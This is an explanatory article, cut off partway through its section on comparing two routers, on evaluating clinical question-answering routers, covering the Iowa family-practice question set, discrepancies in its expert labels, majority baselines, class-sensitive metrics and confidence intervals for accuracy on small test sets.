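# Evaluating clinical question-answering systems: accuracy thresholds, small labelled question sets and the reliability of expert labels

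## Sorting medical questions and scoring the result against expert labels

A clinical question-answering system is a computer program that answers questions written in ordinary language about health or patient care. The user may be a doctor or a patient. Many of these systems first assign each question to a category, which determines what the system does next. It may search the medical literature, ask the user to reword the question, bring in a human, or explain that it deals only with medicine. This sorting step is called routing, the component that performs it is a router, and the categories are its classes.

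Developers usually score a router on a few hundred questions that doctors have sorted into classes. They report the percentage of questions for which the router chose the same class as the doctors. The usefulness of that percentage depends on where the questions came from, how the doctors chose the classes, and what the developers counted.

### Four routing tasks

One task is to hold back questions that no search could answer. A family doctor who asks "What is causing her anaemia?" wants to know about one woman, and the literature contains nothing about her. Such questions are common. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2002), in *Obstacles to answering doctors' questions about patient care with evidence*, took a random sample of 200 questions from family practice and judged that evidence could potentially answer 106 of them, or 53%. A system that treats every question as answerable would also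 search for answers to the other 94, with little result.

Another task is to classify questions by type. A doctor looking for a dose needs a prescribing guide, while one puzzled by a blood result needs a laboratory handbook. In *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions*, Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2000) reduced 1,396 questions to 64 generic types. They suggested that an automated interface could use the type to route each question to a suitable resource.

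A question's urgency is separate from its type. One question in the same paper concerns a woman at the end of pregnancy whose waters have broken but who is not in labour. It is three in the morning, and the doctor wants to know whether she should come to hospital now or could wait four hours. Even a perfect answer would be useless if it arrived later that morning. A router that judges urgency has to distinguish this question from similar-looking ones that can wait a week.

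Finally, a router has to separate clinical questions from the small talk that people type into a chat window, such as greetings, thanks and complaints about parking. *System and methods for automatically identifying answerable questions*, a patent application dating back to a June 2005 filing, describes how a system can return a non-medical question to the user with an explanation that the system handles only medical ones.

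### One question on its way to an answer

In *Classifying Medical Questions based on an Evidence Taxonomy*, Yu, Sable and Zhu built a router that sorts doctors' questions using a "ladder" of four binary decisions. For example, it classifies "What is the drug of choice for epididymitis?" (inflammation of the coiled tube behind the testicle) first as clinical, then as general rather than about one patient, then as answerable with evidence, and finally as about an intervention, meaning something the doctor might do, such as prescribing a drug. Yu and colleagues expected intervention questions to need long, complex answers because they usually describe a clinical scenario, whereas other evidence questions mostly call for a short fact. So for the epididymitis question, the system looks for studies of treatment and composes a full answer from them.

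A mistake at each step affects the doctor differently. If the router misclassifies a question as non-clinical, the system tells the doctor that it deals only with medicine. If the router misclassifies it as a question about a single patient, the system asks the doctor to reword it unnecessarily. A mistake at the third step prevents the search from running, and a mistake at the last step produces a drug name when the doctor needed a comparison of treatments. Because the steps run in a fixed order, a later step cannot correct an earlier mistake.

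The router can also make the opposite mistake and let through a question it should have stopped. If it correctly stops "What is causing her anaemia?", the system helps the doctor to ask something else. Yu and colleagues proposed offering a choice of general questions, for instance about the causes of macrocytic anaemia (with abnormally large red cells) or of anaemia from folic acid deficiency, and answering the one the doctor picks. If the router misclassifies the question as general, the system searches on the original wording and may return a list of common causes, which a hurried reader could take for an opinion about the patient. The harm from routing mistakes varies greatly between tasks. An unnecessary request to reword takes a doctor half a minute, while sending the question about the pregnant woman to the routine queue could lose her the four hours that the doctor was asking about.

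### How the Iowa questions came to be written down

The 200 questions behind the ladder came from a much larger collection that John Ely, a family doctor at the University of Iowa, made with colleagues in the 1990s. *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 1999) describes the fieldwork. Ely's team invited 129 of the 386 family doctors in the eastern third of Iowa, in random order, and 103 agreed to take part. Each doctor received two half-day visits between April 1996 and December 1997, the first from Ely and the second from a research nurse. The visitor stood in a hallway or the doctor's office and, between patients, wrote down the questions the doctor reported.

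The doctors had been asked beforehand, in a letter, to share every question, from a clear-cut one about the dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to the fleeting doubts that doctors normally keep to themselves. The letter acknowledged that revealing ignorance to a stranger does not come naturally. Over 732 hours of observation, the doctors saw 2,467 patients and asked 1,101 questions. They did not look for an answer to 702 of these at the time. They found answers to 318 of the 399 they pursued, spending just under two minutes on average, and only two questions led to a formal literature search.

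This is about as close to real practice as a collection of questions gets, and the wording reflects that. "What is this rash?" appeared 22 times. The visitors recorded only clinical questions about the care of particular patients, and left out requests for facts that the medical record or the patient could supply. Few non-clinical questions could therefore enter the collection, so their rarity there doesn't indicate how much small talk a public chat service will receive. The instructions also seem to have affected what doctors asked. When Ely and colleagues added 295 questions from doctors in Oregon for their 2000 paper, they noticed that the Iowa doctors asked more often about the causes of symptoms and physical findings. The Oregon doctors had been given a narrower request for questions about "diagnosis or management".

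The collection has no urgency ratings. Ely and colleagues did not ask the doctors in the 1999 study to rate how important or urgent a question was, and they list this as a limitation. Anyone scoring an urgency router on these questions would need experts to rate their urgency afterwards, without seeing the patient.

### The evidence taxonomy and its 200 labels

For the 2002 paper, Ely and colleagues selected 200 of the 1,101 questions using computer-generated random numbers. They sorted these with their "evidence taxonomy", which branches four times and ends in five classes.

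The first branch separates non-clinical questions from clinical ones. In the non-clinical example, a doctor asks how to stop a patient with five problems when the appointment has room for one. Clinical questions are either specific or general. A specific question depends on facts about one patient, as in "What is causing her anaemia?" General questions divide again by whether evidence could answer them. One that it could not answer is "What is the name of that rash that diabetics get on their legs?" The questions that evidence could answer are then split by whether they concern an intervention. A question about the drug of choice for epididymitis does, while "How common is depression after infectious mononucleosis?" does not.

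Yu and colleagues used 200 questions with these labels to build and score their routers. They report 8 non-clinical questions, 57 specific, 18 without evidence, 85 about an intervention and 32 not about an intervention. They attribute the labels to the 2002 paper and thank Ely for supplying them, but the counts in that paper are different.

| Class | Ely and colleagues (2002) | Yu and colleagues |
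|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical | 7 | 8 |
| Specific to a patient | 52 | 57 |
| General, no evidence | 35 | 18 |
| Evidence, intervention | 71 | 85 |
| Evidence, no intervention | 35 | 32 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

If these are the same 200 questions, at least 20 changed class between the two papers, because three classes grew by a total of 20 questions and the other two shrank by 20. The number could be higher, since moves in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. A router that reproduced one set of labels perfectly would therefore match the other on at most 180 questions, or 90%. Neither paper explains the difference in class totals. A later revision of the labels seems the most likely reason, though a different sample of questions could also produce it.

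Most of the change is in the no-evidence class, which fell by almost half and is also the class whose meaning is least clear. The patent application, which uses the same taxonomy, describes no-evidence questions as those whose answer is generally unknown. That does not fit the example about skin conditions on the legs of people with diabetes, because dermatologists have names for these conditions and textbooks list them. The example fits better if the class is for questions that have an answer, but not one based on clinical studies. Two careful doctors, one using each reading, would sort a fair number of questions differently.

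In their 2002 paper, Ely and colleagues say only that the investigators reviewed questions, drafted a scheme, coded the questions, revised the scheme and repeated the process. The seven authors were mostly academic family doctors and internists. They do not state who labelled which questions, whether any two of them labelled the same question independently, or how often they agreed on the five classes. The group did measure agreement on its other scheme, the 64 generic types, where 11 coders reached a moderate kappa of 0.53 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance), but agreement on the five classes could have been higher or lower.

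The "evidence" label means that evidence could potentially answer the question, a judgement the investigators made before they searched. (The patent application puts the search first.) They then looked for answers to 20 of the 106 evidence questions, and Ely spent a median of nearly five and a half hours on each. The best support they found was a randomised trial for seven questions, an observational study for eight and opinion for five. The longest search, for "Why is there an increasing incidence of asthma, just in general?", led to the conclusion that no definitive study existed. The sample was, if anything, favourable, because the investigators had picked two of the 20 partly for the likelihood of good evidence. A router trained on these labels learns to recognise questions that sound answerable to an experienced doctor, and for perhaps a quarter of them the literature may contain only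 opinion.

### From labels to scores

A question's reference label is the category that scorers treat as correct. "Reference" is a better word than "true", given the findings above about the no-evidence class. A test set is a collection of questions with reference labels that developers use to score a router but have not used to build it. Developers keep these questions separate because a program can do well on questions it has already seen by memorising them.

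Yu and colleagues had only 200 labelled questions, and setting many aside for testing would have left fewer for training, so they used four-fold cross-validation. They split the questions at random into four groups of 50, trained the router on three groups and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until each group had been the test set once. Every question therefore counts towards the score, and no router is tested on a question it was trained on.

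The results fit into a confusion matrix, a table that compares the reference labels with the router's choices. The invented counts below are for a router that sorts 200 patient messages into routine questions, urgent questions and small talk.

| Reference label | Router chose routine | Router chose urgent | Router chose small talk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 141 | 6 | 3 | 150 |
| Urgent | 7 | 12 | 1 | 20 |
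| Small talk | 4 | 0 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 152 | 18 | 30 | 200 |

Correct choices lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all questions, which is (141 + 12 + 26) / 200, or 89.5%. Most people quote this number, and it weights all mistakes equally, so sending a thank-you note to the search engine counts the same as sending a question about chest pain to the routine pile.

Recall and precision are calculated for one class at a time. Recall, which medical writers often call sensitivity, is the share of questions truly in a class that the router puts there, calculated along a row. For urgent questions it is 12 / 20, or 60%. Of the eight urgent questions it missed, the router sent seven to the routine queue and classed one as small talk. Precision is the share of questions the router puts in a class that truly belong there, calculated down a column. For urgent questions it is 12 / 18, or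 67%. Patients with emergencies depend on recall, while precision affects the nurse who answers the urgent line, because six of the 18 calls were false alarms.

Raising either precision or recall often lowers the other. A router that labelled all 200 messages urgent would have a recall of 100% for that class and a precision of 10%. Some developers therefore report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and stays closer to the lower of the two. For the urgent class in the table, F1 is 63%. F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether a system misses urgent messages or flags non-urgent ones, which is the most important thing to know about an urgency router.

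None of these measures can be calculated from accuracy alone. Yu and colleagues report only overall accuracy for their five-class results. Their best figure is 59.5%, compared with 42.5% for always choosing the intervention class. These figures do not show how many of the eight non-clinical questions the router correctly identified.

### What other systems were tested on

The Iowa questions have their faults, but most developers have used questions further removed from clinical practice. *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, a 2024 systematic review by Kell, Roberts and colleagues, screened more than 7,000 records and included 79 studies. It covered only complete systems meant for health professionals, excluding papers on single components or on systems for patients. The review is therefore indirectly relevant to routers, through the questions that developers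 chose for building and testing their systems.

Only five of the 79 studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations. In nine, the authors wrote the questions themselves, and many others used BioASQ, a series of public competitions with questions written by a panel of experts. The BioASQ questions tend to be highly technical and to have tidy answers. One asks for the most common disease caused by faulty or missing primary cilia, which are tiny hair-like structures on cells. Clinicians in a busy clinic don't talk like that, so testing a router on such questions may not show how it handles ones like "What is this rash?"

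Kell and colleagues judged the quality of the studies using an adapted version of PROBAST, a checklist for research on clinical prediction models. They rated 85% of the systems at high risk of bias, meaning a serious chance that the study's design distorted its result. The main cause was the questions. Most were hypothetical and did not come from health professionals, and many were unrealistically simple or covered too few of the needs a general system would have to meet. Only seven studies had users evaluate the design, the usability or the relevance of the answers. The reviewers ran their search in February 2023, so these findings describe an earlier generation of software. Nine studies used pretrained language models such as BERT, mainly to find or rank passages of text, and the review did not test today's conversational models on the same questions.

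The review is slightly inconsistent about whether any system stated its confidence. According to the abstract, no system communicated how confident it was in its answers or sources, and a later passage repeats this about answers. But one system was rated as communicating uncertainty in the assessment of clinical usefulness, so at most one of the 79 systems did so. Developers could often have provided this information, since nearly all the systems computed a numerical score to choose an answer. They did not show users that score, so doctors had no way to tell a doubtful answer from a well-supported one.

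## Accuracy compared with always guessing the largest class

Of the 200 Iowa questions that Yu and colleagues used, 192 are clinical. A program that labels every question "clinical" therefore has an accuracy of 96%, but it lets through all eight non-clinical questions, which this step is meant to stop. The accuracy from always choosing the largest class is called the majority baseline. It depends only on the make-up of the test set. With two classes, it is 50% when they are equally common and close to 100% when one is rare.

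An accuracy of 80% is well above the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the largest class, if that class holds half of the questions, but below it if the class holds nine-tenths. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, a set of 20 questions to ask about medical algorithms, recommends this baseline as the simplest check that a model has learned anything. It also warns that developers can exaggerate a benefit by choosing a weak competitor or leaving out the comparison.

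### Seven classifiers and six sets of clues

In their 2005 experiments, Yu and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier as question routers, which worked mostly by counting words. K-nearest neighbours finds the labelled questions most similar to a new one and copies their label. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The other four were Rocchio, maximum entropy, probabilistic indexing and BINS, a variant of naive Bayes that pools words with similar features.

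Each classifier used six sets of features. The simplest contained only the words of the question, and the others added or substituted entries from the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that links more than a million biomedical concepts to their synonyms and sorts them into 135 broad types. The types help a router handle words that were not in its training questions. For example, training on a question about treating arthritis can help it classify one about heart failure, because the vocabulary lists both as "disease or syndrome". The software that looked up the concepts made many mistakes. It usually read "pt", doctors' shorthand for "patient", as "pint". Sable checked its output by hand and found that 164 of 769 concept labels were wrong.

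Each decision has 42 runs, one for each pairing of seven classifiers with six sets of clues, all scored by four-fold cross-validation. The paper gives percentages, which can be converted to numbers of questions because the class sizes are known. The table shows the best run for each decision.

| Decision | Questions | Always the largest class | Best router | Gain | Runs above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
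| Clinical or non-clinical | 200 | 192 (96.0%) | 192 (96.0%) | 0 | 0 of 42 |
| General or specific | 192 | 135 (70.3%) | 153 (79.7%) | 18 | 34 of 42 |
| Evidence or no evidence | 135 | 117 (86.7%) | 120 (88.9%) | 3 | 10 of 42 |
| Intervention or no intervention | 117 | 85 (72.6%) | 92 (78.6%) | 7 | 21 of 42 |
| All five classes, by the ladder | 200 | 85 (42.5%) | 119 (59.5%) | 34 | 39 of 42 |

The number of questions shrinks from row to row because Yu and colleagues scored each decision only on the questions that truly reach it. They describe their accuracies on the four two-way decisions as "reasonably high" and the five-way accuracy as not generally high. Ranking the results by gain over the baseline almost reverses that order. The five-way router has the lowest accuracy in the table but the largest gain, while the decision with the highest accuracy has no gain. Yu and colleagues printed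 every baseline and marked the results that beat it.

When separating clinical from non-clinical questions, 14 runs equalled the baseline and 28 fell below it. The support vector machine scored exactly 96.0%, the same as the baseline, with all six sets of clues. It had most likely learned never to answer "non-clinical", though a router that caught one non-clinical question and wrongly stopped one clinical question would have the same accuracy. Each round had about six non-clinical examples to learn from, so never using that label is a sensible way to limit mistakes.

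On evidence versus no evidence, the best of 42 runs reached 88.9% accuracy, only three more questions correct than always guessing the largest class. The gain of 18 questions on general versus specific is better evidence of learning, because most runs beat the baseline on that task.

### Answerable or unanswerable

Yu and Sable had tried an easier task earlier the same year, merging the two evidence classes into "answerable" and the other three into "unanswerable". The merged classes hold 117 and 83 questions, so the baseline is 117 in 200, or 58.5%. Under the class counts that Ely's group published in 2002, it would be 53%. *System and methods for automatically identifying answerable questions* reports that the best run, probabilistic indexing with words and concepts, reached 80.5%, which cuts the number of mistakes from the baseline's 83 to 39. This is the most convincing result from the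 collection.

The patent application also reports F1 for the answerable class, which should be compared with a baseline too. The best run scores 83.0%. A program that always answers "answerable" has a precision of 58.5% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 73.8%. The best router beats this baseline by 9 points on F1, compared with 22 on accuracy. Of the 42 runs, 41 beat the baseline on accuracy, but 23 fall below it on F1.

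In the application, F1 is higher than accuracy for every system, which the inventors take as a sign that the systems lean slightly towards "answerable". That is probably wrong for the best run. If both figures cover all 200 questions together, they fit only one set of counts, in which the router sorted 95 answerable and 66 unanswerable questions correctly. It then chose "answerable" 112 times, five fewer than the number of answerable questions. F1 tends to be higher for a larger class, whichever way the router leans. The same counts give a recall of 81% for answerable questions and 80% for unanswerable ones, so the router did about equally well on both. It would have failed to search for 22 answerable questions and searched for 17 unanswerable ones.

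Much of this success came from common words. When the team removed words such as "of" and "what", probabilistic indexing lost 3 to 7.5 points. For the question "How soon should you ambulate a patient with a deep vein thrombosis?", the strongest signs of an answerable question were "you" and "should", while "thrombosis" counted for little because it was rare. Doctors who want general advice tend to ask what "you" should do. A handwritten rule using a few such words might have come close to the trained routers, and it would have been a more demanding comparison than the application's majority baseline and random guessing.

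Weak comparisons are common elsewhere in medicine. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reviewed algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing, for instance from phone data, and found that about 77% of that literature made comparisons that ignored each patient's baseline state. When a patient's mood seldom changes, it is easy to predict without phone data. A router should likewise beat at least the majority baseline, and a developer who already has a keyword rule should compare the router with that rule too.

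### How errors build up on the ladder

The router that reached 59.5% accuracy used the ladder, a sequence of up to four decisions. To classify a question about an intervention correctly, it has to get all four decisions right, compared with two for a patient-specific question and one for a non-clinical question.

Suppose that every step simply chooses its larger class. The four steps then have accuracies of 96.0%, 70.3%, 86.7% and 72.6%, which average 81%. But every question ends up in the intervention class, and the accuracy of the whole ladder is the product:

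0.960 × 0.703 × 0.867 × 0.726 = 0.425

This is the five-way baseline of 42.5%. Four decent-looking steps add up to a router that has learned nothing.

The best real ladder used support vector machines with words and semantic types, and its four steps had accuracies of 96.0%, 79.7%, 88.9% and 75.2%. If errors were spread evenly across classes and independent between steps, a question would pass all four steps correctly 51% of the time, and a patient-specific question would pass its two steps correctly 77% of the time. Weighting each path by the number of questions that take it gives about 123 correct out of 200, close to the actual 119. The estimate is rough, because the first step probably failed on every non-clinical question, but it shows how errors at several fairly accurate steps can bring overall accuracy below 60%.

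Yu and colleagues tested the third step only on general questions, so its separate score doesn't account for the patient-specific questions that the second step lets through by mistake. In use, the third step also receives these questions, and neither of its two answers is right for them.

The alternative to a ladder is a flat router, which chooses among all five classes at once. With the same clues, the flat support vector machine sorted 108 questions correctly, 11 fewer than the ladder. The best of all the flat routers, probabilistic indexing, sorted 114 correctly. Yu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the taxonomy helps. The results for support vector machines consistently support this, as the ladder did better with all six sets of clues. This is not surprising, because these machines are built for two-way decisions. For the other six classifiers, the ladder did better 16 times,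 worse 17 times and equally well three times, so it had no advantage. The team suggested using a different classifier at each step, since probabilistic indexing had done best on the last one, but did not report testing this.

### Measures that count small classes

Several measures try to prevent a large class from dominating the score. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls of all the classes. With n classes it is

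(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The program that labels every question "clinical" has a recall of 192/192 for clinical questions and 0/8 for non-clinical ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Opitz (2024) explains in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that balanced accuracy is the accuracy a system would have if every class were equally common. Always choosing the same class gives a balanced accuracy of 1/n for n classes, whatever the mix of questions, or 20% for the five-way task.

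Macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores of all the classes. The Matthews correlation, usually shortened to MCC, measures how closely the router's choices and the reference labels go together. For two classes, with one of them called positive, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative questions classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. For a program that always chooses the same class, the formula becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that the coefficient approaches 0 if the empty cells of the table are given a small value that shrinks to zero, and they propose using 0 in this case.

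An invented router makes the differences visible. It catches six of the eight non-clinical questions and wrongly stops 17 of the 192 clinical ones.

| Measure | Always "clinical" | Invented router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 90.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 83.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 49.0% | 66.8% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.41 |

The router does worse than the program that does nothing on accuracy, but better on the other three measures. One of the real runs, Rocchio with plain words, had an accuracy of exactly 90.5% on this task. It may have made a similar trade-off, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

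Balanced accuracy hides false alarms when a class is rare. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) discusses a classifier with recalls of 99% and 95% on its two classes, which give a balanced accuracy of 97%. If this classifier were used on 10,000 messages, 100 of them urgent, it would find 99 of the urgent ones and raise 495 false alarms, so five out of six alerts would be wrong. The Matthews correlation would be 0.40, which partly reflects this problem. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how few questions it may be based on. In the table above, eight questions determine half of the score.

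Macro-F1 responds to false alarms, but like F1 it doesn't distinguish them from misses, and a program that always chooses the largest class gets no fixed score. That program gets 49.0% here and would get 36.9% on answerable against unanswerable. The name is also ambiguous, because some researchers average the F1 scores, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then combine the two averages. The invented router scores 66.8% by one method and 71.3% by the other. Opitz and Burst found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) that the second formula can give heavily biased classifiers misleadingly high scores and can change which system ranks higher. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, or at least stating which formula was used.

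Chicco and Jurman want all scientific communities to prefer the Matthews correlation to accuracy and F1, because it is high only when a system does well on both classes. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) objects that it rewards lopsided decisions. For example, on a set of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, a router that gets 75 of each right has a Matthews correlation of 0.50, while one that gets 90 answerable and 60 unanswerable questions right has 0.52. Both make 50 mistakes, and there is no general reason to prefer the second.

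For routers, the mix of classes matters more than this disagreement. Chicco and colleagues, who favour the Matthews correlation, point out that the share of positive cases in a medical data set is often arbitrary, and that precision and the Matthews correlation are then not very informative about the population of interest. The Iowa questions are a clear example, because the visitors were not meant to record non-clinical ones. Suppose the invented router moves to a public chat service where 30% of messages are small talk, and its recall stays at 75% for non-clinical messages and 91% for clinical ones. Its accuracy is then about 86%, against a baseline of 70%, whereas the same router scored below the baseline on the Iowa questions. When it stops a message as non-clinical, it is right 78% of the time, up from 26%.

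This calculation needs the recall for each class and cannot be done from accuracy alone. Opitz recommends publishing those recalls when there are only a few classes, together with more than one overall measure. His example is a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, which ranked systems by balanced accuracy. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recalls ranged from 64% to 70%, while those of one joint winner ranged from 51% to 88%. Either could be the better choice, depending on which tweets matter. Opitz also read 42 overview papers from such competitions. Fewer than a quarter included a formula for their measure, and nearly three-quarters gave no reason for choosing it or gave only a stock phrase about standard practice.

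### Routers in 2026

Few developers would now train a router on word counts from 150 questions. In *MedRouter* (2026), a language model turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network then scores each of several specialist medical models. The router calls every specialist whose score reaches a cut-off, or the highest-scoring one if none does. This design has no single largest class, so a fair equivalent of the majority baseline would be always to call the specialist that helps most often.

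*MedRoute* (2026) trains its router by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards for good results. To decide which specialists to include, *MedRoute* asked a language model to suggest some for each question and kept those it named most often. A specialty that few questions need may never enter the pool, and then the router cannot choose it however well it is trained. Step-by-step selection is also still in use. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared four designs and chose one that descends step by step through a tree drawn up by experts to select the criteria for grading a health assistant's answers.

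Handwritten rules are still used alongside these. The router in *Medi-Gemma* (2026) looks for a patient number, then for words such as "how many" or "average", which send the query to a route for statistics, so "How many days of antibiotics does pneumonia need?" would go to the hospital's data tables. The router in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) sorts patients' messages into emergencies, routine questions, administrative requests and invalid input. Fixed triggers such as chest pain or severe bleeding bring in a human clinician without waiting for a language model's output. If one message in 200 is an emergency, a router that never calls the clinician makes the right decision about escalation for 99.5% of messages.

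## How much an accuracy score can vary on a few hundred questions

The best router for separating answerable from unanswerable questions sorted 161 of the 200 Iowa questions correctly, or 80.5%. The score would almost certainly have been different if Ely had randomly drawn another 200 questions from the same collection. A developer wants to know the router's true accuracy, which is the share it would sort correctly of all questions of the kind sampled. Nobody can observe the true accuracy, but a short calculation shows how much a sample score tends to differ from it.

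### The standard error

Suppose the true accuracy is p, and the result on one question has no bearing on the next. Score each question 1 if the router gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average score is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p. The variance for one question is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers among n questions has variance np(1 − p). Turning the count into a share divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample score and the true accuracy:

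SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, people use the observed accuracy, p̂, in its place. For 161 correct out of 200, the standard error is √(0.805 × 0.195 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

### Three ways to calculate the interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. The simplest method treats the sample score as following a bell curve, on which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre:

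p̂ ± 1.96 × SE

This is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. For the answerable-question router it runs from 75.0% to 86.0%.

The method takes two shortcuts. It assumes a bell curve, and it calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy instead of the true one. The Wilson interval keeps only the first shortcut. It collects every true accuracy p that would put the observed score within 1.96 of that p's own standard errors. Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation, and with z = 1.96 the answer is

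(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 161 correct answers out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval is 74.5% to 85.4%. Its centre is 79.9%, slightly below the observed score of 80.5%. Adding four imaginary questions to the test, two answered correctly and two incorrectly, would lower the score by nearly the same amount.

The Clopper–Pearson interval drops the bell curve too and works with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end L is the true accuracy at which a score of x or more correct would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end U is the one at which x or fewer would:

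Σ C(n, k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over k from x to n

Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over k from 0 to x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. The interval here is 74.3% to 85.8%. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but its intervals are wider as a result.

All three intervals lie far above the majority baseline of 58.5%, so sampling luck does not explain this router's success. The step that separated evidence from no-evidence questions did not clearly beat its baseline of 86.7%. Its best run got 120 of 135 right, which gives a Wilson interval of about 82% to 93%, with the baseline near the middle.

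The next table shows the Wilson interval for a router that gets 80% right on test sets of different sizes.

| Questions | Correct | 95% Wilson interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67.0% to 88.8% | 21.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 71.1% to 86.7% | 15.5 |
| 200 | 160 | 73.9% to 85.0% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 400 | 76.3% to 83.3% | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.4% to 82.4% | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 78.2% to 81.7% | 3.5 |

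A developer planning a test can work backwards from the desired margin of error to the number of questions needed. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tabulates these numbers using the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified Wilson interval that actually adds the four imaginary questions. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within five points either way takes 245 questions, and to within 2.5 points takes 983. At 95% accuracy, 93 questions are enough for a five-point margin, but that margin matters more there because it is as large as the whole error rate.

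### Miller's proposals and the objection to them

Few developers of language models published any of this until recently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asked them to treat a test as an experiment, with its questions as a random draw from an unseen larger population. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, made five recommendations:

- report a standard error with every score, using the normal approximation
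- adjust it when questions come in related groups
- reduce noise by asking the model each question several times, or by using the probabilities it assigns to its answers
- compare two models question by question
- work out beforehand whether the test is large enough to detect the difference of interest

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept that scores need error bars but object to calculating them with the central limit theorem (CLT) on small tests. The theorem justifies using a bell curve when samples are large. For a perfect score, the CLT-based formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. For a score close to perfect, the interval can extend past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results on a 20-question benchmark.

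They also ran simulations, drawing true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, generating thousands of artificial test sets, and counting how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at every test-set size, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

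Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the title suggests. Miller ends a worked example by advising that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues do not object to the normal approximation on thousands. Their 92.5% is an average that includes true accuracies near 0 and 100%, where the approximation is at its worst. For a router at about 80% on 200 questions, switching from the normal interval to the Wilson interval moves each end by roughly half a percentage point. The choice matters more for high scores and very small samples. Anglin found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true score, the normal interval often contained the true score less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Since the Wilson interval takes no more effort, there is little reason to use the normal one.

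Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of up to 100 questions in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by redrawing the test set at random many times and measuring the spread of scores. Bowyer and colleagues and Anglin likewise found ordinary bootstrap intervals too narrow on small samples. F1 has no Wilson formula because it isn't a simple share. For F1, Anglin adds one imaginary question to each cell of the two-class confusion matrix before bootstrapping, which brought coverage close to 95% in nearly all the simulations.

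### When questions are not independent

Every formula so far assumes that questions are independent. Miller's second recommendation deals with tests that break this assumption, such as reading tests with many questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on 100 maths problems. Intervals that assumed independence contained the true score 99% of the time when each problem came from a different template, but 51% of the time when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

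Grouping by doctor probably has little effect on the interval for the Iowa questions. They came from 103 doctors, so a sample of 200 has about two per doctor. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With two questions per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the interval becomes about 5% wider.

A router built on a language model may sort the same question differently on two attempts, and averaging several attempts removes some of that noise. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking every question twice then cuts the score's variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Counting the repeats as extra questions would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

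### Comparing two routers on the same questions

Developers often want to know which of two routers is better. If both have sorted the same questions, checking whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one router gets right and the other gets wrong, since the rest don't help to separate them.

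Let b be the number of questions that only the first router gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these b + c questions is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The exact test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one:

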